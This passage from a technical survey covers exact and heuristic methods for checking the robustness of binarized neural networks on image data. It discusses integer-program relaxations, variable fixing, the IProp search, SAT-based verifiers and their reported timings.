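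First-layer neurons can easily take the value one half in the relaxation. With 784 pixels and bounds that ignore the budget, a neuron can do so whenever its pre-activation is roughly between −392 and 392, and the pre-activation of a neuron with random weights would rarely exceed 100 in magnitude. The image and the budget therefore hardly matter. Kim and Luedtke's figures fit this. On a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and black-and-white images, the relaxation's average bound on the margin was 45.0 for budgets of both one flip and five.

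For larger networks they express the gap between this bound and the best margin found as a percentage of the largest margin the last hidden layer could produce. The gap averaged 116% for their smallest network and 180% for their largest. The bound can't exceed 100% on this scale, so the best margins found in the largest network averaged −80% or lower. In most of these searches the solver had found nothing close to a failure, but the relaxation still couldn't rule one out.

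### How long the searches take

Khalil and colleagues found that running time rises steeply with network width. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, Gurobi took 27 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and solved every instance to optimality. With two layers of 200, it took 777 seconds, about 29 times as long. At larger budgets, most runs hit the time limit.

The paper gives that limit as 1,800 seconds, but also says that all methods had a three-minute cutoff. An average of 777 seconds is impossible under a three-minute cutoff, so these timings must come from separate, longer runs. Some runs on the wider network may have reached the 1,800-second limit, in which case 777 seconds understates the time a full solution would take. Khalil and colleagues attribute most of the slowness to the weak relaxation. They computed their pre-activation bounds from the reference input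 and the budget, so carelessly chosen constants aren't the whole explanation.

Lazarus and Kochenderfer's searches were much faster, even with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST. They averaged about 0.2 seconds, the longest took 4.54 seconds, and none reached the 120-second limit. The likely reason is that their network first turns every pixel black or white, so only pixels near the cut-off matter, and most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white. The search may therefore have far fewer inputs to vary, although the budget is ten or thirty times larger.

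They also compared these times with those of a verifier for ordinary networks, which averaged 5.47 and 7.12 seconds on a full-precision MNIST network. They report a speed-up of about 20 times for an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, but this compares searches that ended differently. Verifying the binarised controller took 2.37 seconds, and the solver could stop at the first counterexample because the controller violated the property. Verifying the ordinary controller, which satisfied the property, took 41.44 seconds. A second binarised controller, with 8-bit inputs, also satisfied the property and took 5.73 seconds to verify, so a fairer estimate of the speed-up is about seven times.

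### What is hard in principle

No encoding can make every instance easy, unless P = NP. In June 2026, Goyal and Dutta published a proof that the search is NP-complete for inputs of ±1. They also show that it is no easier for grey-scale images when the pixels can vary independently. In their construction, the perturbation can cover the whole image, and the first layer turns each pixel into −1 or +1 by comparing it with 127.5. The remaining layers encode a logical formula, as in the proof for ±1 inputs.

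Khalil and colleagues consider the problem of choosing a single layer's inputs so that as many of its neurons as possible give a desired output. This problem is NP-hard because it can encode MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. Yet Gurobi solved instances with 100 to 500 neurons to optimality in a few seconds, so worst-case hardness is a poor guide to which programs are slow. In practice, the solver slows down when big-M constraints chain several layers together.

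Simplifying the network before the search can also be a hard problem. Neurons in the same layer often share part of their sums. In the five-input network, neurons 1 and 2 both compute x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, compute such shared parts only once. They prove that finding the best way to share is NP-hard, and that even getting arbitrarily close to the best is hard, so they use fast heuristics instead. The hardness result applies to this simplification, not to verification, and even a mediocre way of sharing makes the problem smaller.

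In Goyal and Dutta's easy case, where the patch is a single shade, the search needs only one test per interval between breakpoints at each position of the patch. Their algorithm as printed tests only the breakpoints and one shade below the lowest, which works if every first-layer pre-activation rises with the shade c. But a neuron with pre-activation 1 − c outputs +1 at its breakpoint, c = 1, and −1 at every shade above it, and the printed algorithm would never try a shade above 1. Adding a test inside every interval fixes this and keeps the running time polynomial.

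For 8-bit images, one can also try every possibility. A 10-by-10 patch has 361 possible positions in a 28-by-28 image and 256 possible shades at each position, so the search takes 92,416 forward passes, which is very little computation for a small network.

### Tightening one neuron at a time

For the general problem, most work on speed has gone into valid inequalities, which are extra constraints that every real input satisfies but some fractional solutions don't. Adding them doesn't change the true maximum but can lower the relaxation's bound.

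Han and Gómez (2021), in *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*, worked out the best possible inequalities for one neuron considered alone. They describe its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every real combination of inputs and output. A neuron with three inputs and weights of +1 shows what this adds. It outputs +1 when at least two inputs are +1. The big-M constraint only requires

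h′ ≥ (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1)/2,

so with two inputs on and one off, the output could be one half. The convex hull also includes the inequality h′ ≥ h₁ + h₂ − 1, which forces the output to 1.

In general there are two inequalities for every subset J of the inputs. Write sⱼ = 2hⱼ − 1 for the inputs and s′ = 2h′ − 1 for the output, so that both run from −1 to +1. With R, LB and UB as in the big-M constraints, the version that Kim and Luedtke extended to neurons with biases is

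- Σ (wⱼsⱼ − s′) ≤ (R − LB − 1)(1 − h′)
- Σ (wⱼsⱼ − s′) ≥ (R − UB + 1)h′

where both sums run over J. Taking J to be all the inputs gives back the big-M constraints. A neuron with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to write down, so the script adds inequalities only as they become useful. It solves the relaxation, finds the inequality that the solution violates most, adds it and solves again. Finding it is easy. For the first inequality, J should contain exactly those inputs for which wⱼsⱼ − s′ is positive.

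These inequalities do little when a neuron's inputs are themselves half active, because the convex hull has to contain every average of real behaviours. Averaging all the patterns in which exactly 50 of the 100 inputs are on gives one half for every input, and the neuron outputs +1 for each of these patterns because a tie counts as +1. A mixture in which 50 of every 51 patterns have 49 inputs on and the remaining one has all 100 on can also average to one half for every input, but the neuron is on for only one pattern in 51. The hull therefore allows any output from 1/51 (about 0.02) to 1, the same range as the big-M constraints.

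Kim and Luedtke tested the inequalities on six networks from Han and Gómez, with black-and-white images. Two of the six show the pattern:

| Hidden layers | Budget (flips) | Bound without | Bound with | Time without (s) | Time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 128 | 1 | 80.7 | 15.9 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| one of 128 | 5 | 81.6 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| two of 128 | 1 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 5.3 | 16.3 |
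| two of 128 | 5 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 64.9 | 1,175.9 |

The bound improves a lot with one hidden layer, but hardly at all with two layers and five flips, where the solver hit the time limit on four of the ten images for at least one wrong class. The inequalities increased the average time for every network and budget in this test. Han and Gómez present them as a way to verify robustness by convex optimisation, where the aim is a better bound. In an exact search, each added inequality also makes every later linear program bigger, so the bound has to improve enough to offset the extra work.

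Another limitation is that the inequalities apply only to neurons with binary inputs, so they can't be used for a first layer that reads grey-scale images with 256 levels.

### Pairs of neurons

A single neuron's convex hull contains no information about the other neurons in its layer, although they all receive the same inputs. For example, two neurons with exactly opposite weights can't both have a positive pre-activation. In *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming*, Lubczyk and Neto (2024) therefore describe the joint convex hull of two neurons in the same layer, and add its inequalities as needed.

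According to Kim and Luedtke, the descriptions cover neurons with an even number of inputs, no zero weights and no biases, and improved the relaxation's bound somewhat over the single-neuron version. It is less clear whether the descriptions also sped up the exact search. Kim and Luedtke write "but this does translate to significant improvement" in the ability to solve the problem, where the "but" suggests that a "not" is missing.

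### Fixing neurons layer by layer

Kim and Luedtke instead use the budget. They start from the allowed inputs and work forwards through the whole network, repeating the calculation from the five-input example at each layer to find which outputs are still possible.

The script can fix some neurons' variables without a solver. Every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or +1, so under an ℓ1 budget of ε, changing the pixels changes Σ wⱼxⱼ by at most ε. If the sum can't cross the neuron's threshold, the neuron's output is constant and the script fixes its variable. For each neuron in the next layer, the script assumes that every first-layer neuron still free takes whichever output moves the sum furthest towards the threshold. If the sum still doesn't cross it, the script fixes the next-layer neuron too.

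The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all the free neurons can take their worst values at the same time. Kim and Luedtke reduce the pessimism with inequalities on pairs of neurons. Each inequality rules out one of a pair's four possible combinations: both on, both off, only the first on, or only the second on.

Suppose two neurons have five inputs each, with weights (+, +, +, +, +) and (−, −, −, −, +), and the script has fixed the fifth input at −1. The first neuron is on only if the other four inputs sum to at least 2, and the second only if they sum to −2 or less. Either neuron can be on, but not both, so hᵢ + hₖ ≤ 1 is valid. Without this inequality, the relaxation allows both neurons to be 2/3 when the four free inputs are halfway between −1 and +1.

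To test whether two neurons can both be on, the script maximises the first neuron's weighted sum while requiring the second to be on. If the sum can't reach the first neuron's threshold, the inequality is valid. This test is a small integer program, with one layer and no big-M constraints. Inequalities proved for one layer restrict the possible inputs to the next, which may let the script fix more neurons or prove more pairs there.

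The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the reference input through the network and store the outputs of every layer.
2. Go through the layers from first to last and fix every neuron that can't change.
3. Pass the whole program to the solver, but stop before it branches. If the bound is zero or below, or the solver has found a positive margin, the search is over.
4. Otherwise, go through the layers again, starting from the second hidden layer. Add pair inequalities, and from the third layer on, also try again to fix neurons.
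5. Solve the whole program with everything added, and stop once the sign of the largest margin is known.

The first hidden layer gets no pair inequalities. Each of its neurons reads all 784 pixels, and the budget is small by comparison, so some image can usually push any two free neurons to their extremes together.

The number of candidates is the main difficulty in step 4. A layer of 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs and four possible inequalities for each, or 179,400 in all. The script therefore stores the output patterns it comes across. If a stored pattern violates a candidate, the script discards the candidate without solving anything. It tests the rest starting with the most promising. A candidate of the form "not both on" ranks high if each of its two neurons is off in most of the stored patterns. The script stops testing candidates for that layer after 100 failures in a row.

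### What the experiments showed

Kim and Luedtke trained nine networks on MNIST, with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons and error rates from 2.3% to 7.5%. For each network they picked one random test image of each digit. They gave every method six attempts per image to find the largest ℓ1 budget it could verify. The budget started at 1 and doubled after each success until the first failure, after which each attempt halved the search interval. Each attempt was limited to 3,600 seconds on a desktop computer.

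The methods didn't all arrive at the same budgets, so the main comparison uses the 445 combinations of network, image and budget that all four versions of the single program attempted:

| Version of the program | Searches settled | Mean time (s) | Mean subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 376 | 211.7 | 9,228 |
| with single-neuron inequalities | 370 | 258.9 | 9,501 |
| with fixing | 388 | 40.6 | 78 |
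| with fixing and pair inequalities | 431 | 25.5 | 7.3 |

The table reports shifted geometric means, which give long runs much less weight than an ordinary average. A search that ran out of time counts as 3,600 seconds, so if anything the table understates the advantage of the versions that finished more often.

Fixing alone cuts the number of subproblems by a factor of more than 100 but settles only 12 more searches than the plain program, so it mostly speeds up searches that would have finished anyway. The pair inequalities settle another 43, so they help more on hard instances. Adding the single-neuron inequalities settles fewer searches than adding no inequalities.

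The gains also depend on the size of the network. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, fixing reduced the mean time from 29.4 to 5.6 seconds, and adding pairs raised it slightly to 7.0. For the largest network, with layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100, the plain program averaged 1,183.8 seconds and ran out of time in 11 of 25 searches. Fixing cut the mean to 276.1 seconds, and adding pairs cut it further to 68.3, with one search unfinished. The relaxation gap for this network fell from 180% to 14%, and the average budget that the method could verify rose from 2.17 to 3.88. For the smallest network, that budget was 7.23 with every version, so the extra constraints only saved time.

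Kim and Luedtke repeated the experiment with other norms on a single network, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. The results were less uniform:

- Under ℓ∞ budgets, fixing alone didn't help. It settled 37 of 49 searches, against 38 for the plain program, in about the same time. Adding pairs raised the total to 44 and cut the mean time from 98.6 to 44.9 seconds.
- Under ℓ2 budgets, fixing did nearly all the work. The plain program settled 12 of 22 searches with a mean of 1,215.6 seconds, while fixing settled all 22 with a mean of 9.3. On the larger set of 49 searches that both versions with fixing attempted, pairs raised the number settled from 35 to 42.

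The ℓ∞ result probably comes from how far the first-layer sums can move. On this network, the average ℓ1 budget that the strongest version could verify moves a sum by at most 7.35, while the average ℓ∞ budget can move it by up to about 25. With the larger movement, fewer first-layer neurons are certain to keep their outputs, and each free neuron makes it harder to fix neurons in later layers.

All of this evidence comes from fully connected networks with at most 1,100 hidden neurons, each tested on ten images from the same dataset. The approach also depends on small budgets, because as the budget grows, fewer neurons stay constant and the program becomes more like the plain one.

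### One program or nine

Some of the speed comes from a simpler change, which is to solve a single program that covers all nine wrong classes instead of a separate program for each. In Kim and Luedtke's tests, solving the separate programs took between three and seven times as long. For the smallest network, the mean time was 153.1 seconds with separate programs and 29.4 seconds with the single program. For the largest, the times were 2,852.2 and 710.8 seconds. Over all nine networks, the separate programs left at least one class unfinished in 121 of 399 searches, while the single program ran out of time in 39.

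The advantage was smaller under the other norms, at 143.1 against 78.1 seconds for ℓ∞ and 502.9 against 311.6 for ℓ2. The comparison also put the separate programs at a disadvantage, because each had a fixed limit of 400 seconds and time left over from an easy class couldn't go to a hard one. Running them in parallel on nine machines could recover much of the difference.

### Finding failures and proving there are none

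Most of these improvements lower the upper bound on the margin. This matters most when no failure exists, because the search then ends only when the bound reaches zero, and a weak relaxation can delay this for hours. If the reference input does have a failure within the budget, no valid inequality can lower the overall bound to zero, because the failure satisfies every such inequality. The search then ends when the solver finds an input with a positive margin.

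A tighter bound still helps indirectly, because the solver can abandon parts of the search that contain no failure and use the time elsewhere. Fixing variables helps more directly, because the solver no longer has to branch on them, whether or not it finds a failure. The single program also helps in both cases. When looking for a failure, the solver can pursue whichever wrong class looks most promising, while a script that tries the classes one at a time may spend minutes on several safe ones first.

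Kim and Luedtke say their method's strength is verifying inputs, and their count of 431 settled searches doesn't separate proofs from failures. Their procedure also produces some candidate failures as a by-product. When it tests whether a first-layer neuron can change, it constructs an allowed image that pushes the neuron as far as the budget permits, then runs that image through the rest of the network. The published algorithm uses the outputs only to discard candidate inequalities. Checking whether the network also misclassifies the image would take almost no extra computation.

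The solver relies mostly on general-purpose heuristics to find good inputs, which they do by trying to turn fractional solutions into whole-number ones. Khalil and colleagues suspect that Gurobi's heuristics are poorly suited to neural networks, and extra inequalities do little to fix that.

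## Searching layer by layer from the output back to the input

Khalil and colleagues wrote IProp (short for "integer propagation"), a heuristic that searches for failures by working backwards through the network. It determines which outputs of the last hidden layer would make the network fail, looks for outputs of the layer below that would produce them, and continues down to the input. Each stage is an integer program that involves only one layer of weights. This is much faster than solving one integer program for the whole network, but IProp can miss failures and cannot prove that there are none.

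### What the last hidden layer should output

The last hidden layer is the easiest to deal with, because the margin is a weighted sum of its outputs. If hᵢ is the output of neuron i, written here as −1 or +1, the margin of the target class t over the predicted class y is

Σᵢ (wₜᵢ − w_yᵢ)hᵢ.

Each weight is −1 or +1, so the difference in brackets is −2, 0 or +2. The margin is largest when each neuron outputs +1 if its difference is +2 and −1 if its difference is −2. Neurons with a difference of 0 don't affect the margin.

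Suppose 50 of the layer's 100 neurons affect the margin, and 15 of those already have their ideal outputs. The margin is then 2 × 15 − 2 × 35 = −40. Each neuron that switches to its ideal output adds 4, so switching 11 of the other 35 is enough to make the margin positive.

Calculating the ideal outputs takes no search, but there may be no allowed input that produces them. For each layer, Kim and Luedtke define the set of output patterns that at least one input within the budget can produce. With a small budget, this set may contain only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. If the ideal pattern is not in the set, targeting it directly will probably fail at the last stage, when IProp has to find an actual perturbation. IProp therefore tries to change only a few neurons at a time.

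### One round of the search

IProp keeps an incumbent, which at the start is the unchanged reference input. Each round has six steps:

1. Run the incumbent through the network and compare the last hidden layer with its ideal outputs.
2. Choose S of the mismatched neurons at random. The target is for these neurons to switch and for the neurons that already match to stay as they are.
3. Find outputs of the layer below that meet as many of these targets as possible.
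4. Use those outputs as the targets for the next layer down, and repeat until the first hidden layer has targets.
5. Find a perturbation within the budget that meets as many of the first hidden layer's targets as possible.
6. Run the perturbed input through the network. If its margin is higher than the incumbent's, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, discard it.

The search ends at the time limit or at a local optimum, where no further round would help. The pseudocode doesn't specify how to recognise a local optimum when step 2 is random. It also gives every neuron an ideal output, including those that don't affect the margin. An implementation should leave these neurons out, because their targets restrict the search for no benefit.

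Researchers call this kind of backward pass target propagation, and they normally use it to train networks. Friesen and Domingos (2017), in *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem*, set targets one layer at a time because finding achievable targets for the whole network at once is hard. Their method adjusts the weights to meet the targets, while IProp keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. They also point out that a change in a discrete target is a large jump, and that the only way to be sure it reduces the error is to try it, which is also why step 6 is necessary.

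### The program for a single layer

Steps 3 and 4 solve the same type of integer program. Let hⱼ be the output of neuron j in the lower layer, now written as 0 or 1, and let gᵢ be 1 if neuron i in the upper layer meets its target. With aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(2hⱼ − 1) as before, one way to write the program is:

- maximise Σᵢ gᵢ
- aᵢ ≥ Lᵢ(1 − gᵢ) for every neuron with a target of +1
- aᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(1 − gᵢ) for every neuron with a target of −1
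- every hⱼ and gᵢ is 0 or 1

Setting gᵢ = 1 forces the pre-activation to the correct side of zero, and setting gᵢ = 0 drops the requirement. The tie defect remains, so the solver may count a target of −1 as met when the pre-activation is exactly zero. This only wastes a round here, because step 6 uses the real network.

Step 5 replaces the lower layer with the pixels, under the same limits as in the full program.

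For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the program in step 3 can have 200 binary variables, as many as the full program, but it is faster to solve because it contains only one layer of big-M constraints instead of a chain of them. Deeper networks also benefit from smaller programs. With five layers of 100 neurons, the full program has 500 binary variables, while none of IProp's programs has more than 200. Khalil and colleagues limited each program to 10 seconds, though most needed only a few.

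Often, several patterns in the lower layer meet the same number of targets. IProp then picks the one that differs from the incumbent's outputs in the fewest neurons, since the layers below can probably produce a small change more easily than a large one. It does this by subtracting a small penalty from the objective for each neuron that changes. The total penalty has to stay below 1, or the solver might meet fewer targets to keep more neurons unchanged. In a layer of 100 neurons, a penalty of 0.005 per neuron adds up to at most 0.5.

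### Step size and starting point

The number of neurons to switch, S, works like the step size in gradient descent. If S is small, each round can improve the margin only a little. Increasing S requires larger changes in the lower layers, and there may be no perturbation within the budget that produces them.

Khalil and colleagues start S at 5% of the layer's width and halve it after every five rounds without improvement. A layer of 100 neurons starts with S = 5, and a layer of 500 with S = 25. In the example that needs 11 switches, switching five at a time would take at least three successful rounds, provided no other neurons change. In many settings this schedule found about as many or more failures than the best fixed step size, although Khalil and colleagues hadn't tuned its values.

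The search completes fewer rounds in the same time on deeper networks, because each round solves one program per hidden layer. If every program took the full 10 seconds, a three-minute run would complete nine rounds on a network with two hidden layers, but only three on a network with five, ending before S had been halved once. Programs typically solve fast enough to allow several times as many rounds, but the schedule still has fewer rounds in which to adapt on deeper networks.

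IProp can also start from a better input than the reference. Khalil and colleagues tried inputs from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The iterated version repeats this with small steps and keeps the total change within the budget. On a BNN it must use the gradient of the surrogate function, which can point in the wrong direction, but even a mediocre attack may find a better starting point. Running FGSM for five seconds before IProp raised the success rate substantially in some settings. This shows how much IProp depends on where it starts, since it accepts only improvements and cannot recover once it gets stuck.

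### A failure that IProp can miss

The five-input network, whose hidden neurons have weights (+, +, +, +, +), (+, +, +, −, −) and (+, −, +, −, +), shows how a dead end can arise. To give IProp a second hidden layer, we add a single neuron that outputs the majority of the three, with +1 meaning class A and −1 class B.

With (+, +, +, +, +) as the reference input and a budget of one flip, only flipping input 1 or input 3 makes the network fail, as before.

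The ideal output of the second-layer neuron is −1, which requires at least two of the three first-layer neurons to output −1. All three currently output +1. The penalty on changes rules out switching all of them, which leaves three equally good patterns: (−, −, +), (−, +, −) and (+, −, −). However, the first neuron's pre-activation is 5, and one flip can lower it only to 3, so the budget allows only (+, −, −). The layer's program contains no information about the budget, so the solver's choice among the three is arbitrary:

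- If the solver picks (+, −, −), step 5 flips input 1 or input 3, which produces exactly this pattern, and IProp has found a failure.
- If it picks (−, −, +), step 5 flips input 2, which gives (+, −, +) and meets two of the three targets. The majority is still +1, so the margin doesn't improve and IProp discards the result.
- If it picks (−, +, −), step 5 flips input 5, which also meets two targets and also leaves the majority at +1.

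In the second case, flipping input 1 would have made the network fail, even though it meets only one target. The number of targets met is therefore an unreliable substitute for the margin.

Another round may not help, because the incumbent hasn't changed and step 2 has only one neuron to choose. The next round therefore solves the same program, and a solver that breaks ties consistently will return the same pattern. In a larger network, choosing neurons at random varies the targets and makes such repetition less likely.

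Kim and Luedtke's variable fixing would solve the problem here by showing that the first neuron has to stay at +1. Adding that constraint to the layer's program leaves only one of the three patterns, (+, −, −). Neither paper tests combining variable fixing with the layer-by-layer search. The combined method could still miss failures in larger networks, because variable fixing doesn't identify every unreachable pattern.

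It also wouldn't allow IProp to verify an input, because verification requires an upper bound on the margin, which IProp doesn't compute. Even if IProp solves each of its small programs to optimality, the solution is optimal only for the targets set in that round. Khalil and colleagues therefore suggest using IProp alongside an exact verifier, to find a failure quickly if there is one. An exact solver could also use IProp's best input as its first incumbent, since a forward pass gives the values of all the other variables.

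### IProp against the full program and a gradient attack

Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with the full integer program and with iterated FGSM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of clothing. They trained eight network architectures on each dataset. Five had two hidden layers, with 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 neurons per layer, and the other three had three, four or five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Test accuracy was 90–95% on MNIST and 80–90% on Fashion-MNIST. They then used each method to attack 100 test images from each dataset, with the runner-up class as the target.

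On small networks with small budgets, the full program found the best possible perturbations, and IProp succeeded almost as often. On larger networks and budgets, the full program often ran out of time, and IProp did better. IProp also beat FGSM on nearly every architecture at the budgets tested, and reached higher margins on average.

FGSM led at first, making most of its progress in the first 30 seconds, but IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. The preprint doesn't mention restarting FGSM from random points, a common way to use extra time once a gradient attack has stalled. Restarts might have narrowed IProp's lead.

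The full program's time limit is unclear, so the comparison with it is also uncertain. If the limit was 1,800 seconds rather than three minutes, IProp's advantage on large networks is more impressive than it looks.

The success rates may also include attacks that correct a wrong prediction. Khalil and colleagues count an attack as successful when the target class scores higher than the class the network originally predicted, and they don't mention excluding images that the network already misclassified. At the reported accuracies, a random sample of 100 would contain about 5 to 10 such images for MNIST and 10 to 20 for Fashion-MNIST. This affects all three methods, so it probably doesn't change their ranking much.

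Khalil and colleagues presented the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. In its abstract, they make the same claims but call the gradient attack PGD (projected gradient descent) instead of FGSM. They may have changed only the name, because PGD is essentially FGSM applied repeatedly, usually from a random starting point.

Khalil and colleagues hoped that IProp would eventually help with adversarial training, which adds failure-inducing inputs to the training data to make the network more robust. The full program is too slow for this, and IProp still takes a lot of computation. At three minutes per image, attacking all 60,000 MNIST training images once would take 125 days in sequence, or about nine hours on their 320-core cluster with one image per core. Adversarial training usually needs new attacks as the weights change, and these networks were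 trained for 100 passes over the data.

Almost all the evidence that IProp outperforms gradient attacks comes from the paper that introduced it, because independent tests are hard to find. Kim and Luedtke describe it as successful at finding attacks but unable to verify inputs, and they leave it out of their experiments.

### Local search on ordinary networks

Similar searches exist for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network also divides the input space into cells, but within each cell its output is a linear function of the input instead of a constant.

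*Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) uses this slope in a method called Relax-and-Walk. A linear program, with no integer variables, finds the best input in the current cell. The method then moves 1% further in the same direction, which usually takes it into a neighbouring cell, and solves another linear program there. The walk stops when the next cell offers no improvement. The method finds new starting points by repeatedly solving the linear relaxation of the whole network, each time forcing another randomly chosen neuron on or off.

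Relax-and-Walk was tested on 50 MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons, with an ℓ1 budget of 5 and a one-hour limit. It found a failure for five images where Gurobi, running on the full program, did not. The paper doesn't report how often the reverse happened. Relax-and-Walk's margin was at least 1% better for 34 images and Gurobi's for 15, so local search did better overall but was far from a complete replacement for solving the full program.

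Relax-and-Walk wouldn't work on a BNN without major changes. Every input in a BNN's cell has the same margin, so the linear program couldn't improve the margin or provide a direction for leaving the cell. IProp gets its direction from the targets, and one round can take it to a distant cell, but the targets may be unreachable. Relax-and-Walk avoids this problem because each of its linear programs includes the budget.

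A follow-up by Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also titled *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, examines how much computation to spend on each step of a local search. An older method solves a restricted integer program at each step, covering all the cells that contain the current input. Relax-and-Walk solves a linear program, and the new method only computes a gradient. When progress stalls, it restarts from a random perturbation of its best input, which might also help IProp escape dead ends. Slower steps tend to improve the result more but leave time for far fewer attempts. In two-hour runs on randomly initialised ReLU networks, gradient steps generally gave better results on the larger networks, while linear programs did better on the smallest and shallowest ones.

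Khalil and colleagues found the opposite for BNNs, where IProp's slow rounds found more failures than FGSM's fast steps. This is probably because the gradient of a ReLU network is exact within each cell, while FGSM on a BNN follows a surrogate gradient. But the ReLU networks were also much larger, with up to 80,000 hidden neurons compared with 1,000 in IProp's largest network. At that size, even an integer program for a single layer might take too long to solve.

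## Other solvers for the same search

Like integer programming, Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers can either find an input that makes a BNN fail or prove that none exists, and they have handled much larger networks. Semidefinite relaxations can only prove that an input is safe, while annealers can only find failures. Few papers run two of these methods on the same network, so the large speed-ups papers report are often not over integer programming.

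### Neurons as counting constraints

A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example, the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ means that x₁ is true or x₂ is false.

A BNN fits this format because each neuron only checks whether enough of its inputs match its weights. In the five-input network, neuron 2 has weights (+, +, +, −, −), so it outputs +1 when at least three of x₁, x₂, x₃, ¬x₄ and ¬x₅ are true. Biases and batch normalisation only change the number required.

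Narodytska and colleagues turn each count into clauses with a sequential counter. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the statements to count, the counter has a variable r(i, p) that is true when at least p of the first i statements are true. This happens if p of the first i − 1 were already true, or if p − 1 of them were and statement i is true as well:

r(i, p) ⇔ r(i−1, p) ∨ (ℓᵢ ∧ r(i−1, p−1)).

For neuron 2, r(5, 3) is the output. The drawback is that the formulas get large. A neuron that needs 50 matches out of 100 inputs requires 5,000 of these variables, and a layer of 100 such neurons requires half a million. For a network with 500 hidden neurons, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

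Modern SAT solvers search by guessing values and learning from contradictions. For example, suppose a solver is testing whether neuron 1 can be off in the five-input network, with reference input (+, +, +, −, +) and a budget of one flip. The neuron is on (h₁ is true) when at least three of its inputs are true, and four are true in the reference input.

1. The solver sets h₁ to false and guesses that x₁ is false. This uses up the flip, so x₂, x₃ and x₅ stay true. But three true inputs turn the neuron on, which is a contradiction. The solver records the cause as a new clause, h₁ ∨ x₁.
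2. With h₁ false, the new clause forces x₁ to be true. The solver guesses that x₂ is false and reaches the same contradiction, which gives h₁ ∨ x₂.
3. Now x₁ and x₂ are both true, and a neuron that is off can have no more than two true inputs. So x₃ and x₅ must be false, but that would take two flips. The only assumption left is that h₁ is false, so the solver learns that h₁ is always true.

The solver never considers half-active neurons, which are what make the linear relaxation so weak. But it needed three contradictions to prove what a simple bound on the pre-activation shows in one line. A plain SAT solver also has no margin to maximise, so if the search runs out of time, there is no bound to show how close it came.

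### SAT against an integer program

Narodytska and colleagues gave the same BNNs to a SAT solver, Glucose, and an integer programming solver, SCIP, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. On MNIST, when each pixel could change by at most one grey level, Glucose settled 180 of 200 images and SCIP settled 130. The gap was similar on a harder version of MNIST with patches of photographs behind the digits. When each pixel could change by up to three grey levels, Glucose settled 107 images and SCIP 67, and Glucose proved 20 images safe while SCIP proved 5.

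SCIP's average time on MNIST was shorter, at 31.5 seconds against 77.3, but each average covers only the images that solver settled, and SCIP probably left more of the hard ones unsettled. The comparison also used a plain integer program. Kim and Luedtke's tightened programs came eight years later, and repeating the comparison with those and a faster solver might give quite different results.

A third method splits the formula after the first layer. The solver finds first-layer outputs that some allowed image can produce, then checks whether they lead to a wrong prediction. If they don't, it finds a subset of those outputs that is enough to rule out a failure, and excludes every pattern that contains this subset. Like IProp, the method works on one part of the network at a time, but it is exact, because it only excludes patterns that cannot cause a failure. At one grey level, it settled fewer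 MNIST images than the single formula (171 against 180), but more images of rotated digits (197 against 179).

### Counting inside the solver

Most of the clauses in these formulas exist only to do arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, removed them by changing the solver. Their program, MiniSatCS, stores each neuron as a single counting constraint and keeps running totals of how many of its inputs are already known to be true or false. It uses the totals in two ways:

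- If enough inputs are known, it sets the output. A neuron that needs three true inputs is on as soon as it has three.
- If the output and enough inputs are known, it sets the remaining inputs. If that neuron is off and already has two true inputs, all the others must be false.

The table shows mean solving times in seconds for 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image. MiniSat, which MiniSatCS extends, works here on counts written out as clauses. Z3 is a general-purpose logic solver. RoundingSat works directly with linear inequalities over true-or-false variables.

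| Network | MiniSatCS | MiniSat | Z3 | RoundingSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.002 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, large | 0.66 | 225.9 | 146.6 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.27 | 327.3 | 411.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 206.0 | out of memory | over 3,600 | 301.1 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks in the table also differ in how they were trained, so the times are comparable only within a row.

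RoundingSat is the closest of the four to an integer programming solver, and it solves linear programs during its search. On both CIFAR-10 networks it was within a factor of two of MiniSatCS's speed, while MiniSat was over 1,000 times slower than MiniSatCS on the small one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping the counts intact, which an integer program also does. Jia and Rinard didn't run a MILP solver on these networks, so their experiments don't show how it would have compared.

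Logical formulas also make it easy to ask more complicated questions. Jia and Rinard combined two networks into a system that rejects an image unless both predict the same class. The system therefore fails only when both networks predict the same wrong class, and MiniSatCS took an average of 0.003 seconds per image to determine whether such a failure was possible.

### Training networks that are easier to check

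Even a solver with built-in counting can run out of time on an ordinary BNN. With a limit of one hour per image, MiniSatCS timed out on 65% of the images for one large MNIST network. Jia and Rinard therefore also changed the training in two ways.

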